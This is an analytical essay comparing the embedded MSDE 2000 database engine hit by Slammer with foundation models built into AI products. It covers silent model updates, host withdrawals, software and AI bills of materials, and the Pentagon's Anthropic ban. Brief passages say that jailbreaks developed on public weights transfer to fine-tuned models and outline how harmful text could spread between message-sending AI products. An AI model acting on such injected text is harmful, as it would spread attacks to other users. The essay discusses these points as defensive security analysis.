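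OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It cited earlier violations by companies belonging to Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. The models' performance played no part in the decision. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI also stopped offering Cursor future models, beginning with one called Astra.

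Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, played down the effect, writing that OpenAI's models served "about 5% of Cursor user traffic", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) changed this to 5 percent of customers, which is a different measure because many customers might use OpenAI's models only occasionally. Developers could also have kept the models in Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts or using another company's cloud service.

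OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, it extended Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new end date. On 2 December the companies announced an agreement that kept OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reported that the agreement also brought in Astra and added protections on how SpaceX could use the models' output. The companies did not publish those protections, and according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), they did not disclose the price.

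Cursor's customers therefore kept the models they had, but they probably waited until December to get Astra as part of the standard service. For more than three months, they also did not know whether OpenAI's models would stay. The episode is evidence of a host's power over a product, but not of the damage a sudden withdrawal would do.

An earlier withdrawal did take effect. The AI Central newsletter article *Access Revoked* states that in June 2025 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude models for Windsurf, another programming tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. The article does not describe the effect on Windsurf's customers.

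Microsoft could not easily have done the same with MSDE. It could have stopped licensing the engine for new products, but copies already on customers' computers would have kept working.

### Changes in how a model answers

A developer can replace or adjust a hosted model without changing its name or address. Prompts that a product maker wrote for the old behaviour may then stop working. *You've Changed* (2025), which proposes a way to detect such changes, describes them as often silent and notes that even a subtle one can force a product maker to rewrite its prompts.

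*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured this by running the same prompts on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. The researchers compared dated versions of GPT-4o to imitate an update that a product maker had not noticed. The August 2024 version was on average 48 percent less likely than the first, from May, to write answers that a reader could skim, and 14 percent less likely to mention customer support.

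Most updates in the study changed little or improved the answers, but 22.9 percent of the comparisons showed a decline. Large declines were nearly twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not state. For example, if the old model supplied customer support details without being asked, the maker of a shopping assistant might never think to request them, and the product would depend on behavior that nobody had written down.

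Even when two models score about the same overall, the newer one can get some questions wrong that the older one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* examined this for models that judge whether a search result is relevant. With one set of instructions, switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the older model's correct judgements, and switching back lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's. Losses were much higher for nearly all the models with a different set of instructions, so the product maker's wording affects how much harm an update does.

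Some changes in a model matter only to the software built on it. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tested how well successive commercial models followed instructions. Between the two most recent models, the score fell by 3.9 percentage points when answers had to comply exactly, but by only 0.04 points under looser marking. A person reading the answers might not have noticed the change, but a program that relied on an exact format could have failed.

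Product makers can find such changes by rerunning their tests, but one run is not enough because a model's answers to the same question can vary. Suppose an update lowers a model's chance of passing a test from 90 to 60 percent. A product maker who runs the test once before the update and once after has only a 36 percent chance of seeing a pass followed by a failure. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* uses 50 runs of each test and cites earlier measurements in which single runs missed 42 percent of the questions on which a model had reliably changed.

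The same variation makes a silent change hard to prove. In a small manual test reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the infrastructure. But the model might have written different code the second time, and two days of testing cannot distinguish between these explanations.

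These experiments all tested models and prompts, and none measured a commercial product before and after a silent update. They make it very likely that updates alter products, but they don't show how often customers notice or are harmed.

### Central repair and scattered copies

A host can repair its model, or the filters around it, on its own servers, and every product that uses that version gets the repair. The products' owners don't have to find or install anything. This removes the problem of overlooked copies, which affected First Data and Beth Israel Deaconess in 2003. It also protects customers who have never heard of the model inside their product.

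But the host delivers harmful changes in the same way. A bad configuration update can interrupt many products within minutes, and a repair can break prompts that worked the day before. In 2003 an owner could test Service Pack 3 before installing it, and the accounting program MAS 500 showed why that was sensible. A product maker using a hosted model may be unable to test a repair before it takes effect.

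Some hosts let product makers stay on a dated version of a model while they test its successor. This brings back part of the old problem, since a weakness in that version may remain until the host repairs it or the product maker changes versions. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* notes that hosts also retire models on published schedules, after which product makers must change models or lose access.

Nearly all of the old problem remains with open-weight models. Their developers can publish corrected weights, but they cannot replace the copies others have already made. Each product maker has to learn of the fault, work out whether its model came from the faulty one, and install a new version. A maker that fine-tuned the old weights generally has to repeat that training on the corrected ones and test the product again. Companies that had used merge modules for MSDE were in a similar position.

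If an open-weight model runs on a product maker's servers, the maker can replace it for all its customers at once, but a copy on a customer's own computer may stay there for years. Attackers can study public weights in private for as long as they like, and Tan and colleagues showed that attacks developed this way can work on fine-tuned versions the attackers have never seen.

| | MSDE 2000 | Hosted model | Open-weight copy |
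|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the copy run? | On the owner's computer | On the servers of its developer or a reseller | On the owner's computer or the product maker's servers |
| Who can repair it? | The owner, sometimes only with the product maker's help | The host | Whoever runs the copy, usually the product maker |
| Does one repair reach all users? | No | Yes, for one version at one host | No |
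| Can outsiders reach the fault? | Yes, if their packets can reach UDP port 1434 | Yes, if the product accepts their text or reads it elsewhere | Yes, in the same way, and they can also study the weights |
| Does the same attack work in every product? | Yes, on unpatched copies within reach | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Can the component maker stop the product from working? | Not through copies already installed | Yes, by accident or by choice | Not through copies already made |
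| Does an infected copy attack others? | Yes, automatically | Not by itself | Not by itself |

The last row shows the largest difference from Slammer. None of the experiments described here tested an attack that spread from one AI product to another. Such an attack is conceivable if a product can both read messages from strangers and send its own, because harmful text in one message could lead the model to pass it on. For the attack to keep growing, each product it controlled would have to infect more than one other, on average. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each product would need to reach more than ten others that were open to the attack. An AI product would send messages far more slowly than Slammer sent copies of itself, and its maker could limit how many it sends or require a person to approve them.

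## Lists of components and the duty to disclose them

In 2003 the companies that built MSDE 2000 into their products knew which products contained it, but many of their customers did not. Governments have since promoted the software bill of materials (SBOM) as a way to give customers that information. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of a product's components, with their makers and versions. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) extends the list to models and training data.

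### What a list contains and how owners use it

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes what an SBOM should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which came out on 29 July with the backing of agencies from 13 other countries, replaced a US text from 2021. It has 17 fields, ten of them new. Nine describe the list itself, such as who wrote it, when, and with which tool. The other eight describe each component:

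- its name, producer and version
- its licence
- an identifier, such as a code from a public catalogue of software
- its relationship to the product, for example that the product includes it
- a hash, and the method used to calculate it

A hash is a number that a program calculates from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the number, so two people whose files have the same hash can assume the files are identical.

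Under the 2021 text, a list needed to include only the components that a product contained directly. CISA now also wants lists to include the components inside those components, down to the last level. If an accounting program had included a reporting tool that included MSDE 2000, a list under the old rule could have named the reporting tool and left out MSDE 2000.

An owner who wants to use these lists has to connect several kinds of information:

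1. The product maker produces a list for each release and gives it to the owner.
2. The owner loads the lists for all purchased products into a program that can search them.
3. When a component maker announces a fault, the program looks for the affected component and version.
4. The product maker can add a statement on whether the fault affects its product. One format for this is the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX).
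5. The owner looks up which computers have the product, using a separate inventory.

The third step works only if different companies' lists are compatible. According to CISA, two formats are in wide use, SPDX and CycloneDX.

### The entry for MSDE 2000

Nobody wrote such a list in 2003. But Kaseya told CERT/CC enough about its Virtual System Administrator to fill in most of CISA's fields for the engine inside it:

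| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component name | Microsoft SQL Server 2000 Desktop Engine; also MSDE 2000 |
| Component producer | Microsoft |
| Component version | 8.00.194 |
| Relationship | Virtual System Administrator includes MSDE 2000 |
| Identifier | A catalogue code for MSDE 2000 |
| Hash | Calculated from the engine's program file, sqlservr.exe |
| Licence | Microsoft's terms for redistributing MSDE |

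On 25 January 2003, an owner with lists for all his software could have searched for every product that met three conditions:

producer = Microsoft, and name = SQL Server 2000 or MSDE 2000, and version older than Service Pack 3

The search would have returned Virtual System Administrator. It would have left out a default installation of MonTel, which contained the unaffected MSDE 1.0, and spared its owner the doubt that GRC's page created. It would also have flagged some engines that the owner had already fixed with the July patch, because a list describes the product as its maker shipped it, not the state of a particular computer.

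With the answer, the owner could have gone to the right computers, stopped the engine or disconnected the machines, and called the right suppliers. He would still not have known whether the engine could be reached from outside. The fields also would not have shown whether the product maker had used merge modules, which determined who could supply the service pack. Nor would they have shown whether the product would run with Service Pack 3, which was what customers of MAS 500 most needed to know.

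A search on 25 January 2003 would also have come too late to prevent most infections. The same search on 25 July 2002, when Microsoft added MSDE 2000 to its bulletin, would have given the owner six months' warning. Lists are therefore most useful when a program checks them against new announcements every day.

Such a check could have helped Beth Israel Deaconess and First Data find the database engines on their desktop computers. It would have been little help to Bank of America, which already knew about its servers.

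A product maker could also have produced a misleading list in good faith. Companies often added MSDE when they built the installer, so a list generated from their own source code could have left it out. One of CISA's fields records the stage at which a list was generated, such as the source code or the finished program.

### Log4j and the accuracy of lists

The best-known case of a hidden component since Slammer is Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 its developers disclosed a fault that let an attacker take over a computer by getting a program to record a specially written line of text. Owners then had to find out which of their products contained Log4j.

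The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, investigated the response and published its findings in July 2022. It found no comprehensive list of the products that contained Log4j. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on the response, or about 16 years of work for one person. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

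The Board supported SBOMs but thought those available at the time were of limited use, because companies filled in the fields differently and often left out version numbers. Its report is good evidence that owners needed lists, but not that lists shorten a response, because too few organisations had usable ones to compare.

Later measurements raised doubts about the programs that generate the lists. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (2024), Yu and colleagues ran four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects. All four left out components, and they often produced different lists for the same project.

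Omissions do the most harm when an owner searches his lists for a component with a new fault and finds nothing. CISA wants him to be able to conclude that the fault does not affect him, but he may be wrong if a list has left the component out. CISA also states that tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data, but it gives no measurement to support this and leaves methods for checking accuracy outside the document's scope. It does suggest that owners can use programs that analyse the finished software to look for unlisted components.

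### What the law requires for software

CISA's text creates no legal duty. In the United States, such duties come from industry-specific rules and from contracts. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a company that wants to sell a medical device with software and an internet connection to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The rule has applied since March 2023, twenty years after the Department of Veterans Affairs warned about medical equipment containing the code that Slammer attacked.

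The statute requires manufacturers to give the list to the FDA, but not to hospitals. The agency's guidance recommends, but does not require, that they also give it to users.

Some customers have the bargaining power to demand more disclosure, but a small company buying accounting software does not. Contractors for Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, will have to prepare bills of materials that document components throughout the supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

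The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, because it covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU. As CISA notes, manufacturers must include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation. The Act took legal effect on 10 December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report faults that attackers are actively exploiting. The SBOM duty starts on 11 December 2027.

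Even then, the Act only requires manufacturers to list the components that a product contains directly, the standard CISA has just abandoned. Manufacturers must show the list to the authorities on request but may decide whether to give it to customers. An owner could therefore still not know what a product contains, as in 2003, although a regulator could now get the list from the manufacturer.

### What the law requires for models

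The EU's AI Act puts a documentation duty on developers of general-purpose models, its term for what this comparison calls foundation models. Under Article 53, a developer must give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The information has to help them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes:

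- the tasks the model is intended for and the uses its developer allows
- its release date and how the developer distributes it
- its architecture and number of parameters (the weights, in the main)
- the form and maximum size of its input and output
- its licence
- the type and origin of the training data

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. It does not override trade secret protection. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt if their developers publish the weights and certain other information, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

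The component maker gives this information to the product maker. Article 53 does not require the product maker to pass it on to the owner, so a law firm that buys an AI assistant gains nothing directly.

Other parts of European law come closer to making product makers tell owners which AI model is inside, without making it a duty. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, but providers need not name the model. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the product maker's technical documentation must cover third parties' pre-trained systems where relevant, but that documentation is for the authorities, not the owner.

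EU data protection law can reveal which company hosts the model. If a supplier handles personal data on a customer's behalf, it needs the customer's permission to bring in another company for that work. The customer may therefore learn that the data goes to OpenAI or Amazon, but not necessarily which of their models receives it.

None of these rules gives an ordinary business customer a general right to know which model is inside an AI product. The customer can ask for this disclosure in the contract, and a large customer may get it.

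### AI bills of materials

Official work on AI BOMs began with the argument that AI is software and belongs in the same lists. CISA wrote in 2023 that SBOMs should include models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries then agreed on a general outline, which Germany's BSI published as *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

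The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the details on 12 May 2026. It named 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole AI system, its models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. The models group has 13 elements, including name, version, producer, hash, licence and training methods.

Two of the elements would have applied to a product like Composer 2. A model's description should include its lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. The G7 text also allows a model to have several producers, including companies that worked on different stages of training, whereas CISA wants a single producer for each ordinary component. An entry for Composer 2 could therefore have named both Moonshot and Cursor.

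The text also calls for information on synthetic training data and the tools used to label or filter a dataset. If companies followed the text fully, their lists would include many of the indirect links that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced with ModSleuth.

That would be hard, because even the developers had missed some of those links. An AI BOM that a developer writes from memory will probably omit more than a list of ordinary software components would, because a model's files don't record the other models used to make its training data.

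The G7 elements are not mandatory and do not require companies to inform customers. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) says they could help companies meet some duties under the AI Act, which is a practical reason to adopt them.

### The entry for a hosted model

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reviews contracts and calls a hosted model named Example-5. To save money, it sends simple questions to two cheaper models. An honest list with some of the G7 elements might contain these entries:

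| Element | Entry | What the owner still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Model producer | Example AI | Whether a reseller runs the model |
| Model version | Example-5, latest | Which version reviewed last month's contract |
| Model timestamp | Unknown | Whether the model has changed since the list |
| Model hash | Unknown | Whether two answers came from the same weights |
| System components | Example-5 and two cheaper models | Which model read a particular contract |
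| Data flow | Contracts go to Example AI's servers | Whether anyone forwards them |

The version entry fails because the host can point "latest" to a new model overnight, and the list will look the same. CISA expects a new list with each product release, but here the product maker has released nothing and may not know that anything has changed.

The product maker cannot calculate the hash that would identify the model, because the weights are on the host's servers. Both CISA and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tell list writers to enter "unknown" in that case. A product maker can therefore follow the guidance exactly and still give the owner very little information.

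Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (2026) reported that most makers of legal AI tools can run their products on several companies' models and choose among them by task. Jon Chan of FTI Technology, a consultancy, said his company would switch to an OpenAI model if a client was worried about Anthropic's. A complete component list for such a product would name every model it might use, including some that never process a given customer's documents.

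Product makers can remedy some of these gaps. They can ask for a dated version of the model, where the host offers one, and put the date in the list. They can also record which model produced each answer. For a product that routes requests between models, this record is more useful than a list, because an owner who learns of a fault in one model can find the affected answers.

CISA recognises that makers of online services may change their code so often that issuing a new list each time would overwhelm everyone. It suggests that a customer's program could fetch a snapshot of the current list when needed. But a snapshot or a record is based on what the host tells the product maker. If the host or a reseller supplies a different model, the snapshot or record is wrong, and fingerprinting the model is one of the few ways to check.

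### The ban on Anthropic's models

In 2026 a dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic tested whether companies could find Anthropic's models in their software. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk.

The search began before the designation. On 25 February the department asked two large contractors to assess how much they relied on Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A memo of 6 March gave military commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using them in work on the department's contracts.

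#### What contractors had to certify

The department made two designations, each under a different law. A federal court in California blocked one in March and set it aside in August. The other, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, remained in effect, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), published in mid-November.

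The surviving order reaches well beyond Anthropic's direct customers. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explained in March that the order covers products with "embedded or incidental" information technology and that the relevant contract clause also binds all subcontractors. That wording would also fit products that contained MSDE.

By July, contractors were receiving requests to find Anthropic's products, remove them and certify that they had done so. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes long questionnaires from main contractors to their subcontractors. Some main contractors asked whether anything the subcontractor delivered ran on Anthropic's technology, and whether any supplier further down the chain used it. One form required a company either to certify that a comprehensive audit of internal systems and suppliers had found nothing or to attach a plan to remove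 anything the audit had found.

The requests differed between agencies, and sometimes between offices of the same agency. Many of the questionnaires included a warning that a false statement was a crime. The contract clause itself generally required less. The contractor had to make a "reasonable inquiry" and report within three business days if it found a use that the order covered.

The ban led customers to ask contractors about models inside purchased software, but it is much less clear how thoroughly the contractors looked. Lockheed Martin promised to comply and expected little effect, saying it did not depend on any single AI supplier, according to Newsmax's *Defense Contractors, Like Lockheed, Removing Anthropic's AI After Trump Ban* (2026). That suggests Claude would be easy to replace, but it does not show that anyone had searched the company's software for Claude.

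Product makers searched too. The head of Filevine, which sells software to law firms, told Bloomberg Government that his company was urgently reviewing how the designation affected it and talking to its government clients. Filevine at least knew how it had built its product, but its clients had to rely on the company's answer.

#### What they could find

A contractor could easily find its own contracts with Anthropic, its employees' accounts, and any program on its network that sent requests straight to Anthropic's servers. Claude was harder to find behind another company's service. Meyer points out in *We Don't Use Anthropic* that Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their cloud services. A contractor's network records might then show only traffic to Amazon, which could have almost any purpose.

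Merritt Baer, security chief at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat, "You often don't know which model or provider is actually being used." She advised companies to record every call their systems make to a model. That is good advice for a company's own programs, but the records would not include calls from a supplier's servers. Baer also recommended making suppliers disclose their models.

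Meyer describes a company that was about to assure a customer in writing that it did not use Anthropic in connection with the customer's account. He urged it to wait, because tools it had bought might call Claude without advertising it. His post is a personal account of one unnamed company, but the problem comes from how these products work.

A long chain of suppliers makes such an assurance still riskier. If a contractor depends on 20 suppliers and each has an independent 95 percent chance of answering correctly, the chance that all 20 answers are right is

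0.95^20 = 0.36

The 95 percent figure is invented, and real suppliers may do better or worse. But a contractor who signed for a "verified absence" would often be relying on answers like these, which it could not check.

The order covers work on the department's contracts, and the government acknowledged in court that the order does not ban other commercial use. VentureBeat therefore overstated the task when it wrote that every company doing business with the department had to prove that its workflows did not involve Anthropic. It is still unclear whether the order covers Claude inside a third-party tool that a contractor uses throughout the company, including for defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* raises this question without answering it, and predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

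Law firm commentary and news reports on the ban do not give the number of products in which contractors found Claude, or compare contractors that had component lists with those that had none. The episode is therefore weak evidence on whether AI BOMs would have helped. It is better evidence that AI BOMs were not yet in general use, since customers sent questionnaires instead of asking for an existing list.

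In a January 2026 survey of 200 US security chiefs, 15 percent said they could fully see their software supply chains, up from 3 percent a year earlier. Panorays, the company behind the survey, sells tools for assessing suppliers, and the security chiefs were rating themselves. The 30 or so who reported full visibility may have been thinking of ordinary software rather than AI models on other companies' servers.

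### Objections to disclosure

Product makers may regard their choice of components as a commercial secret. A company that has spent months finding the best model for reviewing contracts does not want competitors to learn which one it chose. CISA makes some allowance for this by letting suppliers restrict who sees a list and mark information as withheld, as long as they do not present it as unknown. The customer may then treat the list as incomplete if something essential is missing.

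Keeping a product's underlying AI model secret is often less valuable than it seems. Cursor's use of Kimi came out within hours. The head of Spellbook, which sells legal AI, told Bloomberg Government that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably the best model for legal work. Details of training data and fine-tuning are more valuable to a competitor. A product maker can keep those private and still disclose the model's name and version, which would be enough for most owners.

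Slammer tried addresses at random, so it could spread without a list of products containing the faulty component. Some people worry that such lists help attackers, but a secret list would have kept the information from owners, while attackers could have found the engine's version by querying the Resolution Service.

The objection is stronger for models, because jailbreaks usually work best when prepared on the base model the product is built on, as Tan and colleagues found. Restricting a list to customers reduces this risk but does not remove it, since an attacker can become a customer. But keeping the model secret gives a product little protection, because attacks prepared on unrelated models often worked too, and an attacker can try to identify the model by fingerprinting.

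A list does not fix faults in the components it names. CISA and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group both accept this, and the G7 text calls an AI BOM insufficient unless owners connect it to tools that look for faults and to security announcements. An owner with a complete list in 2003 would still have had to patch each engine, and in some cases wait for the product maker.

But he would have known whom to call, and he could have asked in July instead of January. With hosted models, the host makes the repair, and a list instead lets the owner see which of his suppliers depend on the same model. A company might find that its help desk, contract review and programming tool all use one host, and arrange a substitute for the most important one before an outage or a withdrawal stops all three.
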